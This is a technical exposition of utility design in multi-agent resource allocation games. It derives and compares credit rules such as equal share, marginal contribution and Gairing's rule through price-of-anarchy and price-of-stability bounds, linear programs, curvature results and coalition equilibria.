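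In a coverage game, the constraint for (j, 0, 1) is μ ≥ 1 + j·f(j) − f(j+1), and the constraint for (n−1, 1, 0) is μ ≥ 1 + (n−1)·f(n). With f(1) = 1, these are the terms in Gairing's formula. For other welfare functions, different constraints can determine the result, and the designer does not need to know in advance which ones.

### Two agents by hand

With two agents, the program is small enough to solve on paper. Set w(1) = 1, and let w(2) lie between 1, as in a coverage game, and 2, where the agents' contributions simply add up. There are nine constraints. The one for (0, 0, 1) requires f(1) ≥ 1, and a higher f(1) would only make the others harder to meet, so f(1) = 1. Two constraints then determine the answer:

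μ ≥ 2 − f(2), from the counts (1, 0, 1),

μ·w(2) ≥ 1 + f(2), from the counts (1, 1, 0).

A higher f(2) relaxes the first constraint and tightens the second. The smallest μ is where both hold with equality, so 2 − f(2) = (1 + f(2))/w(2). Solving for f(2) gives

f(2) = (2w(2) − 1)/(1 + w(2)),

and the guarantee is 1/μ = (1 + w(2))/3. The remaining constraints hold automatically.

| w(2) | Best f(2) | Best guarantee | Equal share | Marginal contribution |
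|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.571 |
| 1.5 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 1.75 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The row for w(2) = 1.5 describes two vehicles that each hit a target with probability ½. The second vehicle adds half as much as the first, so its marginal contribution is 0.5. Using this as the credit gives a guarantee of 2/3. An equal share of 0.75 gives 4/5, and the best credit, 0.8, gives 5/6. For a general success probability p, w(2) is 2 − p after rescaling, and the best guarantee is 1 − p/3.

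The crowding and swapping games again show the tradeoff in choosing f(2). In the swapping game, each vehicle is alone at a target worth 1, which yields its full value because w(1) = 1. Each vehicle could instead go to the other's target and also collect a private target worth 1 − f(2). With f(2) = 0.8, the private targets are worth 0.2 each, so welfare is 2 when it could be 2.4. In the crowding game, both vehicles are at a target worth 1, which yields 1.5. If one moved to an unused target worth 0.8, welfare would be 1.8. In both games, the ratio of actual to best welfare is 5/6. Equal share sets f(2) to 0.75, which raises the ratio to 6/7 in the crowding game but lowers it to 4/5 in the swapping game, where the private targets are then worth 0.25.

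The best rule gives the two vehicles 1.6 in total for a target that yields only 1.5. Whenever w(2) is strictly between 1 and 2, the best rule gives out more in total than the welfare, which violates the second of Vetta's conditions. Scaling the credits down to match the welfare would violate the first, because a vehicle alone at a target would receive less than it contributes. So a designer who considered only rules that satisfy both conditions would miss the best one, even in this small problem.

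### What "tractable" means here

Paccagnan and Marden call the design program tractable because the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the number of agents. The program's size doesn't depend on the number of resources or on which actions the agents can choose. For 30 agents, it has 31 unknowns and 1,801 constraints. They say earlier programs based on smoothness grew exponentially with the number of agents and actions.

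The designer needs only the welfare basis w and an upper limit on the number of agents, and solves the program once. The result is a list of n credits that every agent can store and look up.

The program does not solve the game itself. Finding the best allocation is still NP-hard, and even finding an equilibrium can be intractable.

If there is no limit on the number of agents, the program has infinitely many unknowns, so no solver can handle it directly. For coverage games, Gairing's formula gives the whole rule. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) had the same problem when designing road tolls in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*. They solved a finite program and extended its solution to any number of drivers.

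### Would a more complicated rule do better?

The design program covers only rules that treat all agents alike and give twice the credit for a resource worth twice as much. A designer might hope to improve the guarantee by dropping these restrictions.

As mentioned earlier, giving each agent i its own credits f_i(j) does not improve the worst case, and we can see why from the dual. With different rules, we keep the n equilibrium conditions separate, so the dual has a multiplier λ_i for each agent. It also has a constraint for every choice of which agents use a resource only in E, in both allocations or only in O. If we fix the counts a, x and b and average the constraints over all the ways to assign agents to these roles, we get the original constraint for a single rule, with the same μ and with f(j) equal to the average of λ_i·f_i(j) over all agents. This single rule therefore guarantees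 at least as much as the n different rules.

The argument concerns the worst case over all games. In a single game that the designer knows completely, individual utilities can help a great deal, because the designer could reward each agent for taking its action in the best allocation. The argument also assumes that every agent sees how many others use a resource. If some agents cannot observe others, exchanging two agents also changes who sees whom, so the averaging fails. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) therefore divides the agents into classes and counts a, x and b separately for each class. Singh and Brown likewise use one rule and one multiplier for each class. Each rule can absorb its own multiplier, so the design program remains linear.

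The other restriction is that credits must be proportional to a resource's value. A non-linear rule could, for example, reward sharing more generously on valuable resources than on less valuable ones. Paccagnan and colleagues prove for tolls that this does not help either, and the same reasoning applies to welfare. From any non-linear rule, we can build a linear one by taking the credits it gives on resources worth 1 and multiplying them by each resource's value. Under the linear rule, a resource worth 3 is equivalent to three resources worth 1 that agents always take together, and both rules give the same credits on resources worth 1. Every game with whole-number values under the linear rule therefore has an equivalent game under the non-linear rule, with the same equilibria and welfare. Rescaling extends this to fractions, and fractions can approximate any other values. So the non-linear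 rule cannot have a better worst case than the linear one.

Resources may also have different welfare functions. For example, some areas may need only one camera, while a second camera still helps in others. Chandan and colleagues show that solving a separate design program for each welfare function is enough. The guarantee for games that mix these resources is then the lowest of the separate guarantees.

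This is not true of rules in general. In one example, with three agents that minimise costs, the worst equilibrium costs 2.5 times the optimum with one type of resource and 2 times with another, but 2.6 times when a game contains both. A proof for a mixed game has to use the same λ for every resource, and two arbitrary rules may need different ones. The design programs avoid this problem because the rule each one produces already includes λ. The designer must therefore keep the credits at the scale the programs give. Multiplying the credits for one type of resource by ten would make no difference in a game with only that type, but in a mixed game it would draw agents away from the other resources.

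### A version of smoothness that fits utility design

The linear program also shows how to repair smoothness. Chandan and colleagues call a game generalised smooth if there are numbers λ > 0 and μ > −1 such that

Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i) − Σ U_i(a) + W(a) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a)

for every two allocations a and a*. Here a stands for an allocation again. If a is an equilibrium, the first sum is at most as large as the second, so the left side is at most W(a). It follows that W(a) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a), and the guarantee is λ/(1+μ), as before.

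The proof doesn't depend on how the utilities compare with the welfare, so they can sum to more or less than W. If they sum to exactly W, the two added terms cancel and the definition is the same as Roughgarden's. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant multiplies both λ and 1 + μ by that constant, which leaves the guarantee unchanged. The halved equal-share rule therefore gets its correct value of 3/5. For the optimal rule with three agents, λ = 1 and μ = 4/7 satisfy the new condition, and the guarantee is 7/11.

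In resource allocation games, the best bound from generalised smoothness always equals the true price of anarchy. The dual program finds the best λ and μ in the generalised smoothness condition, written in different variables. We could write a similar program for other kinds of games, with one constraint for each pair of allocations in each game, but it would usually have far too many constraints. The program for resource allocation games stays small because it uses the counts a, x and b.

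As with ordinary smoothness, the guarantees extend to coarse correlated equilibria and to agents that learn by no-regret algorithms. Under Gairing's rule, for example, the long-run average welfare of such agents is at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum. Over the whole class of games, the guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria is the same as for pure equilibria, although in an individual game the worst coarse correlated equilibrium can be worse than the worst pure one. Paccagnan and Marden had given the possibility of better guarantees as one reason to study pure equilibria, but for the class as a whole, pure equilibria have no such advantage.

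The method also works for agents that minimise costs. In *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) computed the best rule for 20 agents when the cost of a resource grows with the square of its number of users. The worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost was 24% higher under equal share than under the best rule, and 49% higher under marginal contributions.

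Chandan and colleagues generated 100,000 random welfare functions for ten agents to see how much a designer can gain when returns diminish. For each function, they drew ten numbers between 0 and 1, sorted them from largest to smallest, and had the j-th agent on a resource add the j-th number to the welfare. They then used the linear programs to compare the best rule with the common-interest utility, and found that the best rule's guarantee was about 1.14 times as high on average. This factor compares worst cases, so it does not mean that the agents would typically achieve 14% more welfare.

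## How good are designed utilities across submodular problems?

The designer has to solve the design program separately for each welfare basis w to learn the guarantee. Paccagnan and Marden also derive a formula that covers every w with diminishing returns and shows which features of w make a rule do well or badly.

### An exact formula

The formula applies if w never decreases, its increments never grow, and w(1) = f(1) = 1. The credit f(j) must never increase with j, and it must be at least the marginal contribution w(j) − w(j−1). Equal share and marginal contribution both qualify. With at most n agents, the price of anarchy is 1/W*, where

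W* = max [w(l) + min(j, n−l)·f(j) − min(l, n−j)·f(j+1)] / w(j)

over all whole numbers 1 ≤ l ≤ j ≤ n, with f(n+1) = 0.

Each pair (j, l) stands for a type of game with a bad equilibrium. A resource worth 1 has j users at the equilibrium and l users in the best allocation, with as few agents as possible using it in both. In moving to the best allocation, min(j, n−l) agents leave the resource and give up f(j) each, while min(l, n−j) agents join it and gain f(j+1) each. The game can also contain unused resources worth the total given up minus the total gained, and still no agent has a reason to move. The numerator is therefore the welfare of the best allocation, and the denominator is the welfare at the equilibrium.

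There are n(n+1)/2 pairs to check. A designer can also optimise f over these pairs with a linear program. For 100 agents, this program has 5,050 main constraints, compared with 20,001 in the general design program. It considers only rules that meet the two conditions on f, but in an example with ten vehicles, the best unrestricted rule also met both.

### Equal share or marginal contribution?

For the marginal-contribution rule, the worst case always has l = j, and the formula becomes

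W* = 1 + max min(j, n−j)·[f(j) − f(j+1)] / w(j), over j from 1 to n.

The rule therefore does badly when one user contributes much more than the next. In the vehicle-target problem, the drop that matters most is between the first vehicle and the second, where the credit falls from 1 to 1 − p. The guarantee is 1/(1+p) for two or more vehicles, or 2/3 if p = 1/2. Vetta's curvature bound gave barely more than one half for ten vehicles with p = 1/2, because it compares the first contribution with the last, and the tenth vehicle adds almost nothing.

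Equal share can leave too many vehicles on the same target. Suppose ten vehicles with p = 0.8 all go to a target worth 1. They are almost certain to hit it, so each receives 0.1. Eight of them could each go to a different unused target worth 1/8, but each would still receive 0.8 · 1/8 = 0.1, so they may stay. If they moved, the two remaining vehicles would still hit the first target with probability 0.96, and the total welfare would be 1.76 instead of 1. The ratio 1/1.76 ≈ 0.568 is exactly the guarantee of equal share for ten vehicles.

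Larger crowds make this worse. Nearly all the vehicles could leave the first target without much reducing the chance of hitting it, and together they could add almost as much elsewhere as the whole crowd yields now. For any p above zero, the guarantee of equal share falls towards one half as the number of vehicles grows.

Paccagnan and Marden say it is unclear whether equal share is generally better than marginal contribution, and suggest using the formulas to find out. The answer depends on w and the number of agents. With p = 1/2, equal share has a better guarantee for two vehicles (0.80 against 0.67) but a worse one for ten (0.63 against 0.67). With w(j) = √j, additional agents on the same resource still add a fair amount of value, and equal share guarantees 0.77 for three or more agents, compared with 0.63 for marginal contribution.

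### A guarantee for every concave welfare function

Neither standard rule guarantees much more than one half for every w with diminishing returns. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* gives a method for constructing rules that do better. If the curvature of w is at most c, the resulting rule guarantees at least

1 − c/e

of the optimal welfare, for any number of agents. For c = 1/2 this is about 82%, compared with 67% from Vetta's bound. A designer who doesn't know the curvature can set c = 1 and still has a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The paper calls the version with c = 1 universal. It is a recipe that turns each resource's w into a list of credits, so the credits themselves still differ from one w to another.

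The recipe starts from n simple welfare functions, which serve as building blocks. In block k, each of the first k users adds 1, and each later user adds only 1 − c:

V_k(j) = (1−c)·j + c·min(j, k).

The paper finds the best rule for each block explicitly. Its credits are F_k(1) = 1 and

F_k(j+1) = max {1 + [j·F_k(j) − ρ_k·V_k(j)]/k, 1 − c},

where 1/ρ_k is the guarantee for that block:

1/ρ_k = 1 − c · k^k · e^(−k) / k!

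For c = 1 and k = 1, the block is a coverage game and the rule is Gairing's. With c = 1, the guarantee rises from 0.632 for the first block to 0.729 for the second and 0.776 for the third, and it approaches 1 as k grows.

The next step is to write w as a weighted sum of the blocks. The increments of block k drop only once, by c, after user k. The weight of block k is therefore the drop in the increments of w after user k, divided by c:

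η_k = [2w(k) − w(k−1) − w(k+1)] / c, for k < n.

The last weight, η_n, makes the weights add up to 1. It can't be negative, because the total drop in the increments is the curvature of w, which is at most c. The designer then combines the credits of the blocks with the same weights:

f(j) = η_1·F_1(j) + η_2·F_2(j) + … + η_n·F_n(j).

For vehicles with p = 1/2 and c = 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first vehicle at a target adds value in every block, for a total of 1. The second adds value in every block except block 1, for a total of 1/2, and the third adds 1/4. A vehicle that shares a target with one other vehicle receives half of 0.418, plus a quarter of 0.814, plus an eighth of 0.904, and so on, or about 0.64. Its marginal contribution would be 0.5 and its equal share 0.75.

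The proof adds up the constraints of the blocks' design programs with these weights. We can also picture each resource as a bundle of n smaller resources, one for each block, that agents always take together. Splitting the resource changes neither the welfare nor any agent's credit. As the previous section explained, the guarantee for a game that mixes types of resources is the lowest of their separate guarantees, provided the designer keeps the credits at the right scale. The lowest here is block 1's guarantee of 1 − c/e. Block 1 itself has curvature c, and no rule can guarantee more for it, so this guarantee is the best possible for the whole class.

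For a particular w, the recipe can guarantee more than 1 − c/e. With p = 1/2, Paccagnan and Marden's formula gives the universal rule a guarantee of about 0.74, while the best rule for this w guarantees 0.78. The paper finds that the universal rule comes close to the best one for every p, but proves no general limit on the gap.

The paper also shows how to use more detailed knowledge of w. If the designer knows an upper and a lower limit on each increment, and limits on how quickly the increments fall, new building blocks can follow the upper limit for the first k users and the lower limit afterwards. The designer solves one linear program for each block in advance and can then combine the results for any w in the class.

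### What a central computer can guarantee

A central computer can achieve the same 1 − c/e in a much broader class of problems. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward, 2013) gives algorithms that do so, up to an arbitrarily small error, for every monotone submodular function under any matroid constraint. Matroid constraints cover agents with different menus.

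They split the welfare into a linear part, ℓ, and a remainder, g, which is still monotone and submodular. The linear part credits each action with what it would add if all other possible actions were already in place. Their algorithms find a solution whose total welfare is at least ℓ(O) + (1 − 1/e)g(O), where O is the optimal solution. By the definition of curvature, ℓ makes up at least a fraction 1 − c of the optimal welfare. That leaves at most a fraction c for g, so the algorithms lose at most c/e of the optimal welfare.

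Sviridenko and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that evaluates the welfare function on only a polynomial number of sets can guarantee more than 1 − c/e. Yet Paccagnan and Marden's best rule often has a higher guarantee. For ten vehicles with p = 0.8, it guarantees 0.688, while 1 − c/e is 0.632.

These results are compatible because the theorem treats the welfare as a black box. The algorithm can query the value of any set but has no information about how that value arises, and the hard functions rely on this restriction. In a resource allocation game, however, the welfare is a sum over resources, the designer knows w, and each agent knows which resources its actions use. The theorem also covers a class of functions with the same curvature, so better results may be possible for a particular w even if another function in the class is harder.

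Barman, Fawzi and Fermé (2020), in *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems*, work out what a central computer can guarantee when it does know w. Their algorithm first solves a linear program that may choose fractions of actions, such as half of one and half of another. It then rounds the fractions to whole actions, with a result at least as good on average as drawing actions at random with the fractions as probabilities. If a resource has x users in the fractional solution, its expected welfare under such a draw is at least what it would be if the number of users followed a Poisson distribution with mean x. The algorithm therefore guarantees

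α = min E[w(Poisson(x))] / w(x), over x = 1, 2, 3, …

In a coverage game, the minimum is at x = 1. A Poisson variable with mean 1 is zero with probability 1/e, so the guarantee is 1 − 1/e. For vehicles, the guarantee is (1 − e^(−p))/p. Barman and colleagues show that α is never below 1 − c/e, and that improving on α is NP-hard if w(j)/j tends to zero as j grows.

*Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (Fahrbach, Liaee and Zadimoghaddam, 2026) gives a faster algorithm with essentially the same guarantee for choosing a fixed number of sets. The algorithm replaces the exact linear program with a gradient method on a smoothed version of the objective. The paper also calculates α for other welfare functions, including log(1+j), for which α is 0.827.

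The hardness result also limits utility design. Coarse correlated equilibria of these games take polynomial time to compute, and a rule's guarantee over the whole class is the same for them as for pure equilibria. As Barman and colleagues point out, a rule that guaranteed more than α would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm that can't exist unless P = NP.

The table compares the guarantees for up to ten agents. The last column gives α, which holds for problems of any size.

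| Welfare | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Best rule | 1 − c/e | Central algorithm (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Vehicles, p = 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.632 | 0.688 |
| Vehicles, p = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.777 | 0.633 | 0.787 |
| w(j) = √j | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.773 |

The best rule matches the central algorithm exactly when each resource counts at most k users, so that w(j) = min(j, k). For vehicles, Barman and colleagues find that the central algorithm can be strictly better, and the gap is about one percentage point when p = 0.5. They leave open whether there is a gap for powers such as √j. For agents that minimise congestion costs, *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) shows that well-designed taxes do as well as any polynomial-time algorithm can.

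In block 1 with c strictly between 0 and 1, no utility rule can guarantee more than 1 − c/e, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time central algorithm that knows w can. The first user adds 1 and every later user adds 1 − c, so w grows linearly and the NP-hardness proof does not apply. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* describes 1 − c/e as the limit for every polynomial-time algorithm, but the theorem it cites is the one about black-box functions. Barman and colleagues list the question as open.

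### Welfare that is not a sum over resources

The rules described so far need a welfare function that is a sum over resources, where each term depends only on the number of agents using that resource. Many submodular functions do not have this form, such as those for sensors that differ in quality. Vetta's theorem still covers them but guarantees only half of the optimal welfare.

Better utilities exist in principle. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* constructs a substitute objective h for any monotone submodular function. Sviridenko and colleagues build h from the non-linear part g of the welfare and combine it with the linear part:

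ψ = (1 − 1/e)·h + ℓ.

If no single change of action raises ψ, the welfare is provably at least 1 − c/e times the optimum. A designer could therefore guarantee this welfare at every pure equilibrium by giving every agent ψ as its utility.

Computing h exactly is difficult because it is a weighted sum of the values of g for all subsets of the agents' current actions, and with 30 agents there are more than a billion subsets. Random samples can replace the exact calculation, but an agent would still need to know what everyone else is doing. No one has proved whether utilities based only on local information can guarantee more than one half in this broader class.

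### How the rules perform in random games

Paccagnan and Marden tested the rules on 100,000 random vehicle-target games with ten vehicles, 11 targets and p = 0.8. Each vehicle could choose one of two randomly drawn targets, and each target's value was a random number between 0 and 1. These games have at most 1,024 allocations, so the researchers could check them all to find the optimum and the worst equilibrium.

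| Rule | Guarantee | Lowest ratio in 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The best rule also did better across most of the distribution. For any ratio up to 0.95, a smaller share of games fell below that ratio under this rule than under either of the other two.

The lowest ratios in the table are a poor guide to how bad these games can get. The worst game for equal share needs all ten vehicles to have the same target on their menus, which would happen in fewer than one in a million of these random games, and the other targets would also need particular values. The worst game for marginal contribution, in which two vehicles could swap targets and also collect private ones, can't occur in this form because each vehicle picks only one target. Real problems may have more regular structure than random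 ones, for example if all the vehicles start from the same base and can reach the same targets.

The second simulation is the data-caching study described earlier, in which 100 stations each store five of 1,000 items. Paccagnan and Marden placed the stations and items on a grid 800 units wide, and users requested each item within 200 units of its position. A station in the middle of the grid could therefore choose from about a fifth of the items. The request rate of the r-th most popular item was 1/r^α, where α now denotes an exponent between 0.6 and 0.9.

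Here the researchers measured the equilibrium that the agents reached by best responses, which may not be the worst one. Even relative to the total rate of requests, which is at least as high as the optimum, the lowest ratios were at least 10% above the theoretical guarantees of 0.5 for equal share and 0.632 for Gairing's rule.

The comparison understates how well both rules did. The stations have room for only 500 items in total, so with an exponent of 0.7, a perfect allocation could serve at most about 79% of requests. The lowest ratios fell as the exponent rose, but without knowing the optimum, it is unclear whether the agents did worse or the problem became harder.

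The caching study compares only equal share and Gairing's rule. It leaves out marginal contributions, whose best equilibrium is always optimal, so it can't show whether a higher guarantee is worth having in typical networks.

### When returns increase

If each additional user of a resource adds at least as much as the one before, the welfare is supermodular. For rules with f(1) = 1 and f(j) ≥ 1 for every j, Paccagnan and Marden prove that the price of anarchy is

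[n/w(n)] / max [j·f(j)/w(j)], where the maximum is over j from 1 to n.

The maximum is at least 1, because the expression equals 1 at j = 1. Under equal share, it equals 1 for every j, so equal share has the best possible guarantee, n/w(n). Other rules do equally well as long as f(j) lies between 1 and w(j)/j, including the rule that gives every user a credit of 1 no matter how many others there are.

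The marginal-contribution rule gives users too much credit in total. If w(j) = j², it credits each of j users with 2j − 1, and its guarantee is 1/(2n − 1), which is 2.6% for 20 agents, compared with 5% for equal share.

Even the best guarantee falls quickly as returns increase more steeply. For 20 agents, it is 55% if w(j) = j^1.2 and 22% if w(j) = j^1.5. In both cases it approaches zero as the number of agents grows, whereas with diminishing returns the best rule always guarantees at least 63%. The cause is the situation described earlier, where no agent gains by being the first to move to a common resource.

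## When is it better to give every agent the common objective?

The simplest choice is to give every agent the welfare W as its utility. This requires no design, and unlike the rules in the previous sections, it works even if W is not a sum over resources.

When every agent's utility is the welfare W, W is a potential, so the best allocation is always an equilibrium. An agent never gains by lowering the welfare, so agents that move one at a time can only improve on the allocation they start from. Designed rules lack both properties. Suppose agent 2 must take resource x, worth 1, and agent 1 can take x or resource z, worth 0.49. In the best allocation, agent 1 takes z and the welfare is 1.49. But under Gairing's rule for two agents, agent 1 receives ½ for sharing x, so it leaves z and the welfare falls to 1. This is the crowding game from earlier with a slightly lower value for the unused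 resource, and the only equilibrium is now the one where both agents take x.

The main argument against the common-interest utility is that its worst equilibrium may reach only half the optimal value of W. Computing W also requires information about the whole system, although agents that move one at a time can avoid this by using their marginal contributions instead.

### The trade-off in coverage games

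Ramaswamy and colleagues asked how good the best equilibrium can be if the designer requires a given guarantee for the worst one. They studied coverage games in which each agent picks one resource, with rules f that never increase and have f(1) = 1.

The conflict appears in f(2), the credit an agent gets for sharing a resource with one other agent. In the swapping game, a low f(2) left the worst equilibrium with only 1/(2 − f(2)) of the best welfare. A high f(2) makes agents crowd together. In the example with x and z, agent 1 prefers to share x whenever z is worth less than f(2), so even the best equilibrium can have as little as 1/(1 + f(2)) of the best welfare.

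To guarantee a price of anarchy of α, the designer must therefore set f(2) to at least 2 − 1/α. The price of stability is then at most

1/(1 + f(2)) = α/(3α − 1).

For α = 0.6, f(2) must be at least 1/3, and the price of stability is at most 0.75.

The credits for larger crowds also matter when α is higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the price of stability of a rule is exactly

PoS = 1/(1 + max (j−1)·f(j)), where the maximum is over j.

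The designer wants every credit to be as low as the target α permits. By Gairing's formula, f(j+1) must be at least j·f(j) − (1/α − 1), so the best choice is to use this value, or zero if it is negative. With no limit on the number of agents, this gives the frontier

PoS = 1/(1 + max (j−1)·(j−1)!·[1 − (1/α − 1)·(1/1! + … + 1/(j−1)!)])

for α between 1/2 and 1 − 1/e. For j = 1 the expression inside the maximum is zero. No rule of this form can do better, and for each α there is a rule that does this well.

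| Price of anarchy | Credits f(1), f(2), … | Best possible price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1, 0, 0, … | 1.000 |
| 0.550 | 1, 0.182, 0, … | 0.846 |
| 0.600 | 1, 1/3, 0, … | 0.750 |
| 0.625 | 1, 2/5, 1/5, 0, … | 0.714 |
| 0.632 | 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180, … | 0.632 |

The first row is the marginal-contribution rule and the last is Gairing's. The frontier is very steep near Gairing's rule, where raising the guarantee for the worst equilibrium from 0.625 to 0.632 lowers the guarantee for the best one by about eight percentage points. The rule (1, 2/5, 1/5, 0, …) therefore looks like a better choice unless only the worst case matters.

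Equal share is a poor choice by either measure. If at most k agents can use a resource, equal share has a price of stability of k/(2k − 1), which is no higher than its price of anarchy.

The frontier is also an upper limit when agents can pick several resources at once, because this larger class of games includes those in which each agent picks only one.

### Why the best equilibrium depends only on crowding

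The formula for the price of stability contains only the crowding terms, (j−1)·f(j). The proof uses the equilibrium with the highest Rosenthal potential. Suppose an agent in this equilibrium moves from a resource with value v and j users to the resource it uses in the best allocation. If other agents are already using the new resource, one of them moves to its own resource in the best allocation, and so on, until an agent reaches a resource that nobody was using.

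Every resource in the middle of this chain has as many users as before. The potential therefore falls by v·f(j) at the start of the chain and rises by the value of the new resource at the end. Since the potential was already at its maximum, the new resource is worth at most v·f(j). If the best allocation also covers the first resource, one user's place there is in the middle of some chain, so at most j − 1 chains start there. Together, these chains add at most (j − 1)·v·f(j).

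An ordinary equilibrium rules out only the first move of such a chain. If agents get little credit for sharing, the first agent does not move even when the whole chain would raise welfare, and this is how the worst equilibria arise. More credit gets the chain started, but it also raises the potential of crowded allocations, and with enough credit one of them has a higher potential than the best allocation.

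A designer can benefit from a higher price of stability by using a learning rule that favours the allocation with the highest potential.

### One extra piece of information

Ramaswamy and colleagues also show that agents can do better than the frontier by switching between the marginal-contribution rule and Gairing's rule, depending on whether a chain of moves could cover something valuable.

Each agent compares the values of two resources. The first is the best resource on its own menu that no other agent is using. The second is the best unused resource that the agents could cover through a chain starting with this agent, in which each agent takes the next agent's place and the last takes the unused resource. If the first is worth at least as much as the second, the agent uses marginal contributions. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

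In the two-agent game from the beginning, the bad equilibrium has agent 1 on x and agent 2 on nothing. Agent 2 can't choose any unused resource, but if it took over x, agent 1 could cover y. Agent 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule, receives ½ for joining agent 1 on x, and does so. Agent 1 can choose y itself, and no chain leads to anything better, so it uses marginal contributions. It then receives nothing for sharing x and moves to y, which gives the best allocation.

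The same rule solves the example with x and z. No chain leads to a resource worth more than z, so agent 1 uses marginal contributions and takes z.

With this switching rule, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is the same as under Gairing's rule. At the best allocation, no agent's chain leads to an unused resource worth more than the agent's own best option, because moving along such a chain would raise the welfare. All agents therefore use marginal contributions there and none can gain by moving, so the best allocation is an equilibrium. To bound the price of anarchy, the proof takes any equilibrium and constructs a second game in which all agents use Gairing's rule. The same allocation is an equilibrium of that game, and the best welfare there is at least as high as in the original.

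Ramaswamy and colleagues call this information minimal and easily attainable. Each agent needs only one extra number, but keeping it up to date may take a lot of communication, because the chains can run through the whole system and change whenever an agent moves. The theorem also leaves open whether agents will reach an equilibrium. Since they switch between rules, Rosenthal's potential no longer covers the whole game, so the earlier argument that improving moves must end does not apply. It is also an open question whether less information would be enough.

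An agent that knows W has far more information than this, yet the price of anarchy of the common-interest utility is only one half.

### Letting agents move together

Even an agent that knows W cannot start a chain that needs a second agent if it can move only by itself. If the two agents can coordinate, they can make both moves at once.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, study agents that share the objective W and can change their actions in groups of up to k. An allocation a is a k-strong equilibrium if no such group can raise the welfare:

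W(a) ≥ W(a_Γ′, a_−Γ) for every group Γ of at most k agents and every joint action a_Γ′.

Here a_−Γ stands for the actions of the agents outside the group. With k = 1, a k-strong equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium of the common-interest game, and with k = n, only the best allocations are k-strong equilibria. The best allocation is a k-strong equilibrium for every k, though games in general may have none. The k-strong price of anarchy is the welfare at the worst k-strong equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. It never falls as k grows, because a larger k can only rule out more allocations.

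In the two-agent game, the agents can leave the bad equilibrium together if agent 1 moves to y and agent 2 moves to x at the same time. This raises welfare from 1 to 2, so the only 2-strong equilibrium is the best allocation.

Common-interest and marginal-contribution utilities no longer give the same incentives when agents can move as a group. If the value of y drops to 0.99, the joint move raises the welfare from 1 to 1.99, so agents that maximise W make it. Under marginal contributions, agent 2 would gain 1, but agent 1's utility would fall from 1 to 0.99. If every member of a group has to benefit, agent 1 refuses, and the welfare stays at about half of the optimum.

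Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013) proved in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* that individual utilities can still guarantee half the optimal welfare in this setting. Their theorem covers games with monotone welfare in which each agent's utility is at least its marginal contribution. It applies to allocations that are stable against groups of any size, and holds even in some games where the ordinary price of anarchy is very poor. But the example with y worth 0.99 shows that agents with individual utilities may still settle on an allocation worth about half the optimum, even when groups of any size can deviate together, whereas agents who all cooperate to maximize W always reach the optimum.

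A group that maximises W also needs less information than the definition suggests. In a resource allocation game, the group's move affects only the resources on its members' menus, so the members can calculate the change in W by pooling what they know about those resources, without hearing from anyone else.

### How large do the groups have to be?

In coverage games with n agents, the k-strong price of anarchy is

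(n − 1)/(2n − 1 − k).

This is the ratio that Filmus and Ward found for local search with k simultaneous changes. An averaging argument like the one Ferguson and colleagues use gives a short proof that it is a guarantee. Start from a k-strong equilibrium, draw a group of k agents at random, and let its members switch to their actions in the best allocation. There are three cases in which coverage can change:

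- If only the best allocation covers a resource, the switch covers it with probability at least k/n.
- If only the equilibrium covers it, the switch uncovers it with probability at most k/n.
- If both allocations cover it, the switch uncovers it only if the group contains all its users at the equilibrium and none of its users in the best allocation. The probability of this is at most (k/n)·(n−k)/(n−1).

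No group can raise the welfare, so the average change cannot be positive. The value that only the best allocation a* covers is therefore at most the value that only the equilibrium a covers, plus (n−k)/(n−1) times the value that both cover. Adding the value that both cover to both sides gives the formula above, W(a*) ≤ [1 + (n−k)/(n−1)]·W(a).

A game with 20 agents and k = 5 shows why the bound cannot be higher. At the equilibrium, one agent covers 19 items worth 1 each, and the other 19 agents do nothing. The first agent could instead cover 15 other items, and each of the other agents could cover one of the original 19. If the first agent switches, welfare falls by 4, and the four agents who switch with it can recover only 4. No group of five can therefore raise welfare, so it stays at 19 when it could be 34.

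The table shows the guarantee for 20 agents and the number of joint actions to check if each agent has ten actions and every group of exactly k agents considers all its options once.

| Group size k | Guarantee | Number of groups | Joint actions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 190 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 1,140 | 1.14 million |
| 5 | 0.559 | 15,504 | 1.55 billion |
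| 9 | 0.633 | 167,960 | 168 trillion |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1 | 10^20 |

With 20 agents, groups must have nine members to match what Gairing's rule guarantees when agents act alone. In large systems, the groups must contain about 42% of all agents. Small groups are therefore a poor substitute for a better utility rule when the aim is to improve the worst case in coverage games.

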